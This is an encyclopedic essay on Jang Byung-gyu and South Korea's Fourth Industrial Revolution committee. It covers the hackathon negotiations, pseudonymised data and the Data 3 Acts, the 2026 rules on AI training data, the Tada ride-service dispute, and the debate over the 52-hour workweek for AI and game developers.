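# Jang Byung-gyu on AI policy: South Korea's Fourth Industrial Revolution committee and after

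## Jang Byung-gyu and the committee he chaired

Jang Byung-gyu (장병규, also spelled Chang Byung-gyu; born 1973) is a South Korean software entrepreneur and investor. He founded Krafton, the game company behind *PUBG: Battlegrounds*, and in 2017 became the first chairman of the Presidential Committee on the Fourth Industrial Revolution. The committee, made up of private experts and government members, deliberated on technology policy. Korean governments used "Fourth Industrial Revolution" to mean economic change driven by AI, data and networks, so the post put him near the centre of the country's early AI policy.

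Jang's views still matter, partly because he has money and institutions behind them. Krafton, which he chairs, has a declared policy, called AI First, of organising its work and investment around AI. On 1 December 2026, Hwang (2026) reported in *크래프톤, AI에 5270억 베팅... 데이터센터 세우고 GPU 확보* that the company would put 527 billion won into AI, set up a subsidiary for AI data centres and buy more graphics processors to develop its own models. In August 2026, KAIST, the science and technology university where Jang studied, planned to have him chair a committee on start-up education (Park, 2026, *'배충식표' KAIST 혁신에 네이버·크래프톤 가세*).

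Jang thinks that people with opposed interests in a new technology should negotiate its rules. He also thinks that talent decides who does well in AI, and that the law should give skilled people more freedom over their hours than the 52-hour weekly limit (40 regular hours plus 12 of overtime) allows. He wants the private sector to lead and the state to help. The committee under him supported wider use of pseudonymised data (personal data altered so that nobody can identify the person without additional information). Several of these ideas went into the committee's October 2019 recommendations to the government, where it takes some care to separate Jang's views from the committee's.

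### From KAIST to Krafton

In a speech to would-be founders on 28 October 2026, Jang said that he first devoted himself to mathematics at university, then felt he had reached his limits and turned to a student club and writing software (Kwak, 2026, *장병규 크래프톤 의장 "익숙한 영역 벗어나야 새로운 가능성 열린다"*). He received a bachelor's degree in computer science from KAIST in 1995 and a master's in 1997.

In 1997 Jang and seven others founded Neowiz, an internet company, where he was chief technology officer. He left in 2005 and started First Snow, a search company. Naver, the country's dominant search business, bought its technology the next year for 35 billion won. In March 2007 he founded Bluehole, a game developer. Jang credits the trial and error with its online game *TERA* in North America with teaching him enough about foreign markets to judge that *PUBG* could sell worldwide. He also founded BonAngels,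 an early-stage venture firm. Bluehole's group took the name Krafton in November 2018, when Jang had been chairing the committee for a year.

Much of what Jang later said about policy seems to reflect this history. A search company that sells itself within about a year is mostly a team of engineers and their code, and an early-stage investor often meets young firms struggling with rules written for an older kind of business. This is an inference from his career, not an explanation Jang has given. He was also the chairman of a game developer when he came to the committee, so he had an employer's interest in the looser limits on working hours that he argued for.

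### Why Moon's government created the committee

Klaus Schwab, the founder of the World Economic Forum, introduced the idea of a fourth industrial revolution at the forum in 2016 and in a short book the same year. He argued that steam, electricity and computing had each remade the economy, and that technologies joining the physical, digital and biological worlds were now doing it again. Jeremy Rifkin, who wrote *The Third Industrial Revolution*, disagrees, arguing that the third is still in its early stages. South Korea took up Schwab's version with enthusiasm, which Korea Information Society's *"Fourth Industrial Revolution" fever in Korea* (2017) documented at the time. When President Moon Jae-in formally launched the committee in October 2017, he promised a "people-centered" revolution.

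The government set out its reasons in a response plan that the ministries jointly published in November 2017. The Seoul office of Japan's trade organisation translated it as *革新的成長に向けた人中心の「第4次産業革命対応計画」* (2017). The first reason was slowing growth. The Bank of Korea put the economy's potential growth rate at 3.7% a year for 2006–2010 and only 2.8% for 2016–2020. Youth unemployment had also become the leading social problem. Over ten years, output had risen 28.6%, while an official index of the quality of life had risen 11.8%.

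The ministries also criticised their own past methods. They wrote that growth had depended too much on the state and the large companies, and that research policy had sought quick results by catching up with other countries. Governments had kept issuing new lists of favoured industries: nineteen "future growth engines" in 2014, nine national strategic projects in August 2016, and twelve new industries that December. With so many overlapping lists, no field could count on steady support. The ministries concluded that private companies should lead and that the government should improve the market around them and act as an early buyer. Jang would argue for something close to this over the next two years. The government already agreed with him on the general principle, and his disagreements with it were about what the principle meant in practice.

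### AI in the response plan

In the plan, the ministries grouped AI with data and networks as "intelligence technologies" and proposed to spread all of them through twelve fields. Six were industrial, such as medicine, manufacturing and vehicles, and six were social, such as transport, welfare and defence. The ministries proposed using AI in nearly every field, for example to shorten the search for drugs, help doctors diagnose cancer and heart disease, and predict crop yields and the army's need for spare parts. South Korea had no separate National AI Strategy until December 2019.

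The ministries themselves estimated that South Korea was behind, with intelligence technology that scored about 70 against 100 for the world's best. Only 6.5% of firms with 50 or more employees used big data, and the expected shortage of specialists averaged 3,290 a year until 2022. Yet the country ranked first or second in the world on the International Telecommunication Union's index of information technology, so a lack of broadband was not the problem.

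The remedies that bear most directly on AI were these:

- The government would train 46,000 specialists in software, AI, big data and cybersecurity by 2022, and recruit researchers from abroad in fields where the country was weak, AI among them.
- It would open public and private data for training AI systems from 2018, and fund research on new methods of machine learning and inference until 2021.
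- It would write ethical standards in 2018 to keep social prejudice out of data and algorithms. In the same year it would prepare a legal basis for people harmed by an automated decision to demand the reasons for it.

The ministries also attached a forecast that deserves some suspicion. They expected the programme to be worth up to 128 trillion won in 2022, a figure that a government research institute had adapted from work by the consultancy McKinsey. It is the sum of the upper estimates for new sales, lower costs and gains to consumers; the lower estimates add up to about 51 trillion won. The promised 162,000 to 371,000 new jobs came from multiplying the expected new sales by 15.39 workers per billion won. The calculation does not subtract the jobs that automation would remove, although the ministries expected fewer assembly workers, telemarketers and bank tellers.

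These statements come from the ministries that signed the plan, not from Jang. The ministries gave his committee a role in carrying it out.

### Members and dates

The first committee had 20 private members, including Jang, and five government members, according to Son's *Videogame developer Bluehole's chairman recognized by South Korean government*. The private members included the head of Startup Alliance, an organisation that supports new companies. The president's science and technology adviser handled administration, and other ministries could send people when an agenda item concerned them.

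Accounts differ on when Jang's chairmanship began and ended. Son writes that the State Council, South Korea's cabinet, appointed him on 16 August 2017, but that may be the day the cabinet approved the committee's founding rules. The committee's official meetings were due to start on 26 September, and Moon launched the committee in October, so "autumn 2017" is a safe date for the start.

Accounts differ on when Jang's chairmanship ended, with some giving 2019 and others February 2020. The length of his term probably explains the difference. *Fourth industrial revolution committee holds ninth meeting Monday*, a 2018 broadcast report, mentions that the committee had changed its members the month before, beginning its second term with Jang still in the chair. Terms seem to have lasted a year, judging by the appointment of the next chairman, Yoon Sung-ro, an AI researcher at Seoul National University.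 Ryu's *Professor Yoon Sung-ro of Seoul National University Appointed as Chair* reports that Moon appointed him from 14 February 2020 to 13 February 2021. A one-year term that began in 2018 would have run out in 2019, so Jang's appointment most likely expired then, and Yoon took over the chair in February 2020.

Jang's committee answered to the president, but some online biographies mistakenly say he also headed a special committee of the National Assembly, the country's parliament. The error is understandable because the Assembly had its own Fourth Industrial Revolution special committee, which The Asia Business Daily lists among the past posts of a politician whom Moon later chose as a minister.

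### What the committee could decide

The committee's formal remit was wide. It discussed national strategy and reviewed the ministries' plans and results, on subjects from data and networks to welfare and education. The ministries' response plan also made it responsible for coordinating policy between ministries and bringing about social agreement. The plan ends with several pages of tasks and the ministries responsible for each, but it assigns none of them to the committee. The ministries wrote the detailed strategies and managed the work. The Ministry of Science and ICT even prepared the committee's analysis and policy options.

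*Plan to Respond to the Fourth Industrial Revolution for Innovative Growth* (2025), an entry in the OECD's database of AI policies supplied by South Korea's contact point, describes the committee as the central body for coordinating policy and puts spending on the plan at about a billion euros a year. Any money the committee spent on its own staff and meetings was separate, and it did not run the plan's programmes.

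The committee's legal basis was also weak, because it rested on a presidential decree, not on a law passed by the Assembly. (A library record for the interior ministry's *정책기획위원회의 설치 및 운영에 관한 규정* (2018), the rules of another advisory body, lists the committee's rules as Presidential Decree No. 31385, in their January 2021 version.) A president can rewrite or cancel a decree without asking parliament, and the committee itself could not change a statute. The press sometimes missed this. After the committee's fourth meeting, where it sorted personal data into real-name, pseudonymised and anonymous kinds, Block Media wrongly wrote that it had "loosened" the rule on using such data. A few lines later, the article correctly said that the committee would recommend that the Assembly loosen the privacy law. The Assembly passed the change in 2020, in the amendments known as the Data 3 Acts.

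The most useful evidence of the committee's power over the ministries is its own assessment of its first two terms, adopted in 2020 under Yoon Sung-ro and quoted by Bu in *4th Committee Strengthens Government Policy Recommendation Function, Reflecting on "Tada Issue" Response*. The committee took credit for the social agreement behind the Data 3 Acts, but admitted to "not significantly driving substantive changes in government policies" and to failing to lead on sensitive disputes such as the one over Tada, a van-hailing service. A new leadership that wants a bigger role has a reason to judge the old one harshly, but the remedy it chose also suggests that ministries did not have to wait for the committee's recommendations under Jang. The committee would issue recommendations two or three times a year instead of once, and arrange for ministries to draft their policies after the recommendations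 came out.

The government went further in 2021 and made the prime minister co-chair. Cha, in *Jung Sye-kyun*, described the change as a move from a single private chairman to a "control tower" for data policy. Koo, in *Launch of the 4th Industrial Revolution Committee 4th Term*, counted 34 members: the two co-chairs, 19 private members and 13 from the government. Officials had a fifth of the seats in 2017 and, counting the prime minister, about two-fifths in 2021. Yoon Sung-ro told the first meeting under the new arrangement that a single ministry could solve hardly any of the committee's tasks alone. The prime minister outranks the other ministers, whose cooperation a businessman in the chair can only request. The change partly reflected the committee's new responsibility for national data policy, but it also suggests that the private chairman had lacked the authority he needed.

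The stronger version did not last long. In 2022 the science ministry gave the next president, Yoon Suk-yeol, a plan to abolish the committee, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Moon Administration's 4th Industrial Revolution Committee Abolished After 5 Years*. South Korea's present body, the National AI Strategy Committee, dates from September 2025. It is also based on a decree, but the law firm Shin & Kim's *'AI 컨트롤타워' 국가인공지능전략위원회 구성 본격화* (2025) lists powers to coordinate AI policy between ministries and check whether they carry it out. President Lee Jae-myung had promised to lead AI policy personally.

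Jang did not have a prime minister as co-chair. To change a rule, his committee had to get the people fighting over it to agree, then hope that the ministries and the National Assembly would follow. To reach agreement, the committee created a closed discussion between the opposing sides, which it called a hackathon.

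## Regulation and data: the case for negotiated rules

Jang thinks that when a rule blocks a new industry, those who stand to gain or lose should agree on how to change it. This approach failed in the case of Tada's basic ride service. On 4 May 2020, less than three months after leaving the chair, he apologised on Facebook for the end of the service, as Bu reported in *Former 4th Industrial Revolution Committee Chairman Jang Byung-kyu*. He wrote that the public had freely chosen a ride that cost more than a taxi, and that as a citizen he was sorry the country had stopped it. As the former chairman, he also apologised for "not preventing such a situation in advance".

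Jang counts customers' choices in favour of a new service, and he thinks the committee should have resolved the conflict before it ended in a ban. Negotiation also has advantages he didn't mention in his Facebook post. A ministry that writes a rule alone usually knows less than the businesses and campaigners who will live with it, and people who lose without a hearing tend to keep fighting in parliament. The drawback is that negotiation favours organised groups, and Tada's passengers, whose choice Jang cited, had no association to represent them.

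### How a hackathon worked

The committee borrowed the word "hackathon" from programming contests in which teams work almost without a break until they have something to show. Its version had three stages: finding a dispute worth discussing, running the talks, and following up on the result with the ministries.

The best outside description of the talks comes from Korean Progressive Network Jinbonet, a digital-rights group that campaigned against the data laws that followed them. Its *Data protection in the age of big data* (2019) describes full-day discussions among people from industry, civil society, universities and government. The early hackathons generally ran over two days.

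Agreement meant the participants accepted a common position, but it could be partial. On personal data, for example, they agreed on the concepts and left open what companies could do with the data. Ministries still had to turn even a complete agreement into policy or a change in the law.

The committee held its first four hackathons between December 2017 and September 2018. Their topics included financial technology, location data, medical devices, electronic signatures, personal data, drones, public bodies' use of cloud computing, home-sharing and transport services. By February 2021, a year after Jang left, the committee had completed its ninth hackathon, according to Cha. At least four and at most eight therefore took place under Jang.

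### Why AI developers wanted more data

Before 2020, a South Korean company generally needed a person's consent to use data about them for a new purpose or to pass the data on. A comparative legal study, *개인정보, 가명정보, 익명정보에 관한 4개국 법제 비교분석* (2018), gives the example of a chest X-ray with no name or patient number. If the law treats the image as personal data, the hospital needs the patient's consent to give it to a company training a diagnostic system. A company that needs many thousands of images might have to give up. Yet hardly anyone could identify a patient from an X-ray, because authorities keep searchable registers of fingerprints but not of X-rays. The study criticizes South Korea for interpreting "personal data" so broadly that low-risk material fell under the same rule as high-risk material.

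The ministries took a similar view in their joint plan for a data and AI economy, *데이터·AI경제 활성화 계획* (2019). They argued that machine learning depends on large amounts of data from varied settings to perform well, and that strict privacy rules had discouraged companies from using the data they had. They put the South Korean data market at about one four-hundredth the size of the American one, and ranked the country 31st of 63 for its use of big data. These figures are better evidence of a weak market than of its cause. The ministries also blamed shortages of specialists and infrastructure, and noted that the government had opened about 25,000 public datasets, compared with 233,000 in the United States, so privacy law could explain only part of the weakness.

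Lawyers disagreed about whether this was a question of deregulation. Koo Tae-eon, in *인공지능 시대에 개인정보보호의 새로운 패러다임*, proposed that companies either ask for one broad consent or seek advance consent only for sensitive and identifying details and use the rest freely. In a companion essay, Kim Bo-ra-mi replied that people's control over their data is a right, and that a government cannot treat the rules protecting it as red tape. Kim cited the Cambridge Analytica scandal, in which a political consultancy obtained data on millions of Facebook users, as a sign of the risk to democracies when that control fails.

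### What the two sides agreed

Companies and campaigners both had reasons to dislike the existing rules. In 2016 the previous government had issued guidelines that no longer treated "de-identified" data as personal data, so companies could reuse and share it without consent. The privacy statute contained no such concept. Jinbonet reports that by August 2017, 20 companies had used the guidelines to combine 340 million entries of customer data. Jinbonet and other groups responded by filing criminal complaints against the companies and the agencies that had combined the data. Companies therefore had permission that might not hold up in court, and data was still being shared despite the campaigners' objections.

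In two hackathon meetings in 2018, the participants agreed to drop "de-identification" and to use three categories based on the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR):

- **Personal data** identify someone, as a hospital record with the patient's name does.
- **Pseudonymised data** need a key to identify anyone. The hospital might replace the name with a code and store the key separately. Because somebody could still work out who the patient is, the law continues to treat the record as personal data.
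- **Anonymised data** no longer allow anyone to identify an individual. The number of patients a hospital treated in a year is an example.

Pseudonymised data, the middle category, made a compromise possible. Developers could keep records about individuals, which are far more useful for training than totals, while the data stayed under privacy law. But the participants could not agree on who should be able to use this data and for what, a question with financial consequences for companies that wanted to build products.

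Choi recounts in *The 'Data Highway' Mentioned by Moon Takes One and a Half Years* that the committee, chaired by Jang, approved a strategy for the data industry in June 2018. Members of the ruling party introduced three bills that November. The main one, amending the Personal Information Protection Act, let companies process pseudonymised data without consent for statistics, scientific research and archiving in the public interest. It also let designated institutions combine datasets from different companies. The second moved the privacy provisions of the online networks law into the Personal Information Protection Act, under the Personal Information Protection Commission. The third created a similar permission for credit data.

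The main parties mostly agreed on the bills, but parliamentary deadlock held them up until January 2020. The Assembly then passed all three over the objections of the small Justice Party.

These were decisions of the committee, the government and the Assembly. Jang chaired a body that wanted wider use of data, but he did not necessarily support every provision of the Data 3 Acts. The hackathon's agreement supports the distinction between the three categories but does not settle how far commercial use should go.

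### The privacy objections

Jinbonet objected mainly to the phrase "scientific research". The bill defined it as research that applies scientific methods, including technological development and privately funded research. Jinbonet called this definition close to a tautology. The bill's stated reasons included developing new products and services, so a company could label almost any analysis of its customers as research and share the data with another company. Jinbonet wanted to limit the exception to work that adds to public knowledge and whose results are published.

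The government replied that the amendment matched the GDPR, whose explanatory text also counts technological development and privately funded research as scientific research. Jinbonet accepted that the bill borrowed these phrases, but pointed out that Britain's data regulator excludes market research and customer satisfaction surveys from the definition. It also argued that the GDPR attaches stronger safeguards to the exception. For example, the South Korean bill let a recipient keep pseudonymised data indefinitely, while ordinary personal data must be deleted once it has served its purpose. I think the government has the stronger argument on the definition and Jinbonet on the safeguards.

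Re-identification was a practical worry too. Between 2011 and 2014, a pharmaceutical information centre sold details of 4.7 billion prescriptions to the South Korean branch of IMS Health, a health-data company, for 1.6 billion won without the patients' knowledge. IMS Health Korea maintained that the data were no longer personal because encryption hid the patients' national registration numbers. Harvard researchers Latanya Sweeney and Ji Su Yoo then showed that anyone could easily undo the encryption.

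Supporters of the new law could answer that this was an argument for replacing the old approach, since pseudonymised data now remain under privacy law. The legal scholar Kim Hyun-kyung, in a paper on pseudonymisation and the right to halt processing, adds that using such data affects individuals only slightly, because the data do not directly identify them. The act also requires companies to use anonymous data where that is enough. This answer works best for a single, well-protected dataset and less well when a telecoms company and an insurer combine their records, because each extra detail makes a person easier to recognise.

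The dispute over consent went to court after a mobile phone carrier refused a customer's October 2020 request not to pseudonymise the customer's data for research, statistics or archiving. Five customers sued. The Seoul High Court sided with them in 2023, but the Supreme Court overturned that judgment in July 2025. It held that pseudonymisation reduces the risk of identification and so differs from the kinds of "processing" that people have a right to halt. It also cited the legislature's aim of encouraging the use of data for AI and other technologies. The right to halt processing does not cover data that a company has already pseudonymised, so objecting beforehand had seemed to be the customers' only option. The ruling leaves people with very little say over whether companies use their data in this way.

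### Training AI on personal data in 2026

Pseudonymisation suits tables better than pictures. A company can delete a column of names, but photographs with the faces removed are useless for training face recognition. In 2019 the ministries were already planning to fund training data that included 18 million images of Korean faces and 500,000 clips of people moving. The privacy commission's 2022 guidelines covered only structured data until the commission extended them to images, audio and video in February 2024, as the law firm Hwawoo (2024) explained.

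Developers still found the result inadequate. Bang (2026), in *"AI용 데이터 쉽게 활용"*, gives the example of a self-driving car, which has to learn from posture, small movements and the positions of people and objects on the road, details that blurring can destroy. Until now, companies that needed original recordings could use them only in a regulatory sandbox, a trial in which the government suspends certain rules temporarily and under conditions.

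The Assembly passed a general rule on 20 August 2026. It takes effect on 9 March 2027, so at the start of December 2026 companies cannot yet rely on it. Shin & Kim set out the conditions when the bill was in committee, and its main contents did not change afterwards. A company may use personal data that it collected lawfully for another purpose if:

- anonymised or pseudonymised data would make the AI hard to develop;
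- the company has put the required safeguards in place;
- the project serves the public interest, protects the interests of the person concerned or others, or brings a wider social benefit, and is very unlikely to harm anyone's interests unfairly.

The privacy commission must approve each project, although it can shorten the procedure for one that closely resembles an earlier case. Approval can exempt the company from several ordinary rules, including limits on sensitive data and some requirements to notify the people concerned. For riskier projects, the company must first assess the dangers, and the commission publishes a summary. Shin & Kim call this, in effect, a licensing system.

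An approved company can lose permission to use the data if it does not start within six months without a special reason, the journalist Jang Yu-mi (2026) notes in *AI 개인정보 특례 내년 3월 시행*. On 23 November the commission proposed rules under which companies would have to name a responsible person and destroy the data once they no longer need it, Park Jin-young (2026) reported in *AI 개발에 개인정보 이용 시 책임자 지정*. Since 11 September 2026, the maximum fine for serious violations of the privacy law, such as repeated gross negligence or harm to at least ten million people, has been 10% of a company's total revenue, up from 3%, according to a 2026 Hwawoo briefing.

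This goes well beyond what the 2018 hackathons agreed, since it allows the use of data that still identify people. The method also differs, because a regulator judges each project and the people in the recordings do not take part. Kwon (2026), in *AI, 안전 검증하면서 혁신으로 나아가야*, raises the same point about the sandbox trials that preceded the law. One trial involved filming unconscious patients in a trauma room and asking for consent afterwards. Kwon accepts that such projects serve the public, but points out that the patients, pedestrians and callers never applied to join an experiment.

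### Tada and the taxi drivers

Tada was a harder test of negotiation. The service, which started in October 2018, let passengers use an app to hire an 11-seat van with a driver. To passengers it looked much like a taxi, but larger and more expensive. South Korean law barred car-rental companies from supplying drivers but made an exception for vans with 11 to 15 seats. Tada's operator, VCNC, used this exception to run a city-wide service.

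The taxi drivers had money at stake. The state limited the number of taxis and set their fares, and an owner-driver in Seoul typically had to buy a licence from another driver for about 70 million won. For many older drivers, the licence was also their retirement savings. Tada carried passengers on the same streets without a taxi licence, so each new van could reduce the value of those savings. The drivers had followed the state's rules and could reasonably ask why a company that had found an exception should not bear the same costs. Several drivers killed themselves in protest against ride services in 2018 and 2019.

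The taxi associations refused to join the committee's hackathon on transport services in September 2018. They had reason to refuse, because the law already protected them and taking part would have meant accepting that this protection was open to discussion. The committee could neither make them attend nor offer them compensation, such as a state purchase of licences, so Jang's method could not work with a party that preferred no agreement.

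Prosecutors then charged Lee Jae-woong, head of VCNC's parent company Socar, and Park Jae-wook, head of VCNC, with running an unlicensed taxi business. On 19 February 2020 the Seoul Central District Court acquitted both men and their companies. According to Song's *Prosecution Appeals 'Tada' First Trial Not Guilty Verdict*, the court reasoned that the arrangement rested on valid rental contracts and that treating it as an illegal taxi service would stretch a criminal law too far. The prosecutors consulted advisers from the start-up and taxi industries before deciding to appeal. Some advisers thought Tada had simply used an exception the law allowed.

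In March 2020, before the appeal was decided, the Assembly amended the transport law to allow vans with drivers only for tourism, on hires of at least six hours or trips to and from airports and ports. It also created a licence for app-based services that paid contributions towards the taxi industry. The amendment made Tada's existing service impossible, though supporters could fairly call it a compromise because it gave new services a legal route into the market. VCNC ended the service on 11 April, sold vehicles and took voluntary resignations. The Supreme Court upheld the acquittals on 1 June 2023, but the ruling concerned the old law, so it did not make the service legal again.

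In May 2020, Jang went beyond an apology and asked people who agreed with him to keep telling the transport ministry to bring Tada back. That was ordinary political pressure for one side, and it fits awkwardly with a belief in negotiated rules. Perhaps he felt free to take sides after leaving office, or had concluded that passengers would count only if they spoke up. His successor, Yoon Sung-ro, was more cautious. On the day of the acquittal, Yoon said that Tada had to coexist with existing industries and that the government needed to help, as Bu reported in *Yoon Sung-ro "Committed to Regulatory Innovation"*.

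### The committee's own verdict

On 28 April 2020, the committee adopted its review of its first two terms. In the review, it claimed credit for the consensus on data and admitted failure on Tada, whose basic service had ended less than three weeks earlier.

The admission is more convincing than the claim to credit. On data, the hackathons achieved something real by giving the legislature workable categories that opponents who had been filing criminal complaints agreed on. But "consensus" is too strong a word for laws that civic groups opposed to the end, largely over the question the hackathons had left open. Data probably differed from Tada because companies and privacy groups both disliked the 2016 guidelines they would be left with if the talks failed, whereas the taxi industry could accept the law as it was.

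The committee's remedies dealt mainly with its weakness in government. According to Bu, it planned to involve ministries from choosing a topic through to the follow-up, and to create a department for the hackathons. Closer ties with ministries might have helped an agreement last after the talks, but they gave a reluctant industry no new reason to attend.

Yoon kept the method anyway. When companies complained in May 2020 that the draft decree for the Data 3 Acts would obstruct the use of data, he offered to hold a hackathon if they needed one, according to Cho's *Controversy Over Obstructive Enforcement Decree*. By April 2021 the committee had also asked four law and policy professors and a lawyer to find the legal provisions that still blocked the use of data and to work out changes with the ministries, as Cha described in *4th Industrial Revolution Committee Launches Data Opening and Utilization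 Legal System*.

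## Talent, working hours and the state's role in AI: the 2019 recommendations

In October 2019, four months before Jang left the chair, the committee issued non-binding recommendations to the government. They covered how the country should train, employ and regulate people as AI changed the way companies compete, a broader scope than that of the hackathons, which took one disputed rule at a time.

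Jang favoured giving skilled people more freedom over their working hours. The committee made a milder request, that the government stop applying the 52-hour limit uniformly. That could mean exempting a few hundred researchers or whole industries, and much of the later dispute has been about how broad the exemption should be.

### Why talent was supposed to decide the outcome

The argument has three premises and a conclusion about labour law. The reasons given here for each step are a reconstruction, not the committee's wording.

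1. AI changes what companies compete on. A factory can plan its output from its machines and staff, but a team training an AI system often cannot tell which approach will work until it has tried several. The advantage goes to whoever tries and learns fastest.
2. Few people can do this work well, and they can move to another company or country. A firm with money and data but without these people will probably lose to one that has them.
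3. Officials cannot know in advance which attempts will succeed. The state should therefore pay for education, open its data and remove obstacles, and leave companies to choose what to build.

If this is right, a law that counts hours is a poor fit for skilled AI work, because the value of that work depends on its results.

The second premise was already common in South Korea. On 10 October 2019 Lee Seong-whan, an AI professor at Korea University, gave a conference talk on training AI specialists, *인공지능 시대의 인재 육성*. His slides included a press headline urging companies to fetch AI experts even from hell, and a chart of the world's 50 most valuable companies, most of which used AI. Jang was one of many making this case, so his agreement with later policies on AI talent does not show that they came from him.

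The argument is weakest where it moves from talent to working hours. Sought-after workers can bargain for good terms, so they may not need much legal protection, but that does not justify exempting the testers, artists and junior programmers who work beside them and are easier to replace. Sought-after workers may also leave a country where they are expected to work 70 hours a week. In Financial News' *Rather Than Easing the 52-Hour Maximum Workweek Regulation for R&D* (2025), Yeo Young-jun, a researcher at the National Assembly Futures Institute, says that engineers at American technology companies choose to work longer because they hold stock options and gain when the company does. Yeo therefore recommends incentives over a looser limit. Employers can offer a share of the profits without any change in the law.

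### How the limit works

Before 2018 the longest legal week was 68 hours, because work on days off did not count towards the overtime limit and could add 16 hours. The 2018 amendment to the Labour Standards Act included those hours in the limit, which cut the maximum week to 52 hours.

The government promulgated the amendment on 20 March 2018 and phased it in by size of employer:

- **1 July 2018:** public institutions and workplaces with 300 or more employees.
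- **1 January 2020:** workplaces with 50 to 299.
- **1 July 2021:** workplaces with 5 to 49.

Hana Bank counted about 822,000 workplaces with 5 to 299 employees. They made up 99.6% of the workplaces the working-hours limit would cover and employed 79% of the workers. An employer who breaks the limit risks up to two years in prison or a fine of up to 20 million won.

The labour ministry gave employers time to adjust at the start of each phase. Kim (2020) reported in *SME 52-Hour Workweek Guidance Period Ends* that large employers had until the end of March 2019 and workplaces with 50 to 299 employees had until the end of 2020. The limit therefore did not yet apply to a typical start-up when the committee issued its recommendations in October 2019. The committee could draw on the experience of large companies, but it had to predict how the limit would affect small ones.

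The law was also less rigid than the phrase "52-hour limit" suggests. Under one arrangement, an employer can schedule long weeks if short ones balance them over a set period. In February 2019 a council of unions, employers and the government agreed to extend that period to up to six months. Even so, Cho Sung-il (2019), in *주 52시간 근무제도, 일하는 방식의 패러다임 변화를 위한 촉진제*, found that Germany and Britain left more to employers and workers, who could distribute hours as they liked if the average stayed below a ceiling. Because both countries kept a ceiling, the comparison supports the committee's milder request better than it supports a general exemption for skilled people.

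### The case for keeping it

South Koreans worked very long hours when Moon's government took office. Ahn Ju-yeop and colleagues at the Korea Labor Institute (2017) cited OECD figures of 2,069 hours a year in South Korea in 2016, against an average of 1,763 among member countries and 1,363 in Germany. They recommended counting work on days off as overtime, which the Assembly did the next year. The OECD's *Good jobs for all in a changing world of work* (2020) reported that more than one in ten Koreans worked 60-hour weeks. When the 52-hour limit took effect, Moon called it a "fundamental solution" for protecting lives, according to the World Economic Forum's *South Korea has limited a working week to 52 hours* (2018). He expected fewer deaths from overwork, industrial accidents and sleep-deprived drivers.

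Labour groups worried more about the exceptions. In a November 2018 paper against flexible scheduling, Lee Na-rae and Choi Min of the Korea Institute of Labor Safety and Health argued for a daily limit on working hours, because a weekly average does not limit the hours worked in a single day. They reported that 18.4% of employees already worked ten hours or more on at least ten days a month. They also argued that flexible scheduling reduces workers' control of their time, because the timing of long days depends on the employer's workload.

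The main difficulty for Jang's position is that "freedom over working hours" assumes employees choose their own hours. In a game studio, the pressure usually comes from a release date, and the industry calls the weeks of very long days before a launch "crunch". An employee who could refuse in theory may not dare to when the rest of the team stays and a manager decides on bonuses and the next project. A legal limit helps because employees don't have to refuse individually.

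Jang, who owns about 15% of Krafton, also had an employer's interest in looser limits. That is a reason to give his account of what skilled employees want less weight than the employees' own, though his argument may still be right, and someone who has run start-ups knows things about them that a labour inspector does not. After the culture ministry discussed looser hours for game developers on 30 April 2026, the union committee for workers at Nexon, NCsoft, Netmarble and Smilegate, four of the country's large game companies, called the idea a "revival of crunch mode", according to Inven Global's *Game Workers' Union Criticizes Ministry of Culture, Sports and Tourism's Push*.

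A defender of Jang could reply that union officials do not speak for engineers who want to work late on projects they chose, or for a founder's first few employees, who may hold shares. That is a fair point about some people, and it would justify an exemption that individuals can enter and leave freely, with a penalty for employers who punish those who leave.

### What the figures on hours and productivity can settle

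Average working hours fell after the reform, from 1,993 a year in 2018 to 1,915 in 2021, according to Japan's NLI Research Institute (2023). The whole fall cannot be attributed to the limit, because the period included the pandemic and hours had been declining for decades. The institute also reports that factory workers lost overtime pay. Large companies with unions made up some of the loss through higher wages, but workers elsewhere were less likely to get such raises.

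*주 4.5일제 도입의 현실과 과제*, Han Kyu-min's paper for a free-market institute, puts annual working hours in 2022 at 1,901 for South Korea and 1,752 for the OECD. Han points out that South Korea has many self-employed people and few part-time employees, which raises its average. When the Korea Development Institute, a government think tank, adjusted for this, the gap narrowed by about 31%.

Productivity is also lower, with KDI putting output per hour at $39.60 in 2018, compared with $53.40 across the OECD. Unions can read this as a sign that long hours are wasteful, and employers as a sign that the country needs them. The figure is an average across the whole economy, so it is little help in judging whether an AI researcher achieves more in a 60-hour week than in a 50-hour one. Comparing similar research teams before and after the limit reached them would be a useful test, but neither side has based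 its case on one.

### Attempts to loosen the limit

The next president, Yoon Suk-yeol, tried to change the limit for everyone. His government's plan of 6 March 2023 would have let employers count overtime over a month, a quarter, half a year or a year. Lee So-hyung explains in *윤석열 정부의 「근로시간 제도 개편방안」 논란* that twelve hours of overtime every week comes to about 625 hours a year, but an employer counting by the year could use only 440. The plan would therefore have lowered the yearly overtime maximum by about 30% while allowing much longer individual weeks. Employers would have had to guarantee 11 hours of rest between working days or keep each week to 64 hours.

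The government presented longer weeks as a way to encourage people to start families (Fortune, 2023). The public was not persuaded, and the government paused the plan for review after 15 days. Yang Kyung-soo, who led one of the two main union federations, told a forum opposing the plan that 500 people a year were already dying of overwork. The episode suggests that voters judge such a reform by the longest week it allows, even if total hours over the year fall.

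Since then the proposals have become narrower. In December 2025 Goh Dong-jin, an opposition lawmaker and former president of Samsung Electronics, used Asia Economy's series *The Clock Is Ticking for AI in Korea* to explain a bill to exempt AI research. The head of Startup Alliance made the start-ups' case in the same series. In August 2026 Kwon Oh-hyun, a former Samsung Electronics chairman, asked for exceptions for semiconductor research and for businesses creating something new. According to Kim's *Semiconductors Competing on the Global Stage*, Kwon noted that the United States and Japan exempt some professionals.

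Asia Economy reported in August that the labour ministry itself had proposed an exemption that summer for research and production staff in high-tech industries. One option would have removed the limit for managers and researchers in the top 3% of earners, if they consented. This option probably fits the talent argument best, because very high pay is a reasonable sign that someone can bargain. Unions objected, and the ministry changed its position. The industry minister, Kim Jung-kwan, kept pressing for exceptions and cited China's "996" schedule of 9 a.m. to 9 p.m., six days a week. The politician Cho Kuk replied that the practice was dehumanising and now illegal even in China.

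Game companies have made no more progress. In October 2025 their leaders, including Krafton's chief executive, Kim Chang-han, met President Lee Jae-myung at a Krafton venue and asked for flexibility in the 52-hour workweek. Lee promised a review that would make sure workers came to no harm, according to Asia Economy's *Game Company Leaders Call for Flexible Application of 52-Hour Workweek*. By June 2026 the companies had been asking for eight years for wider use of "discretionary work", in which an employer and the workers' representatives agree on how many hours to count as time worked.

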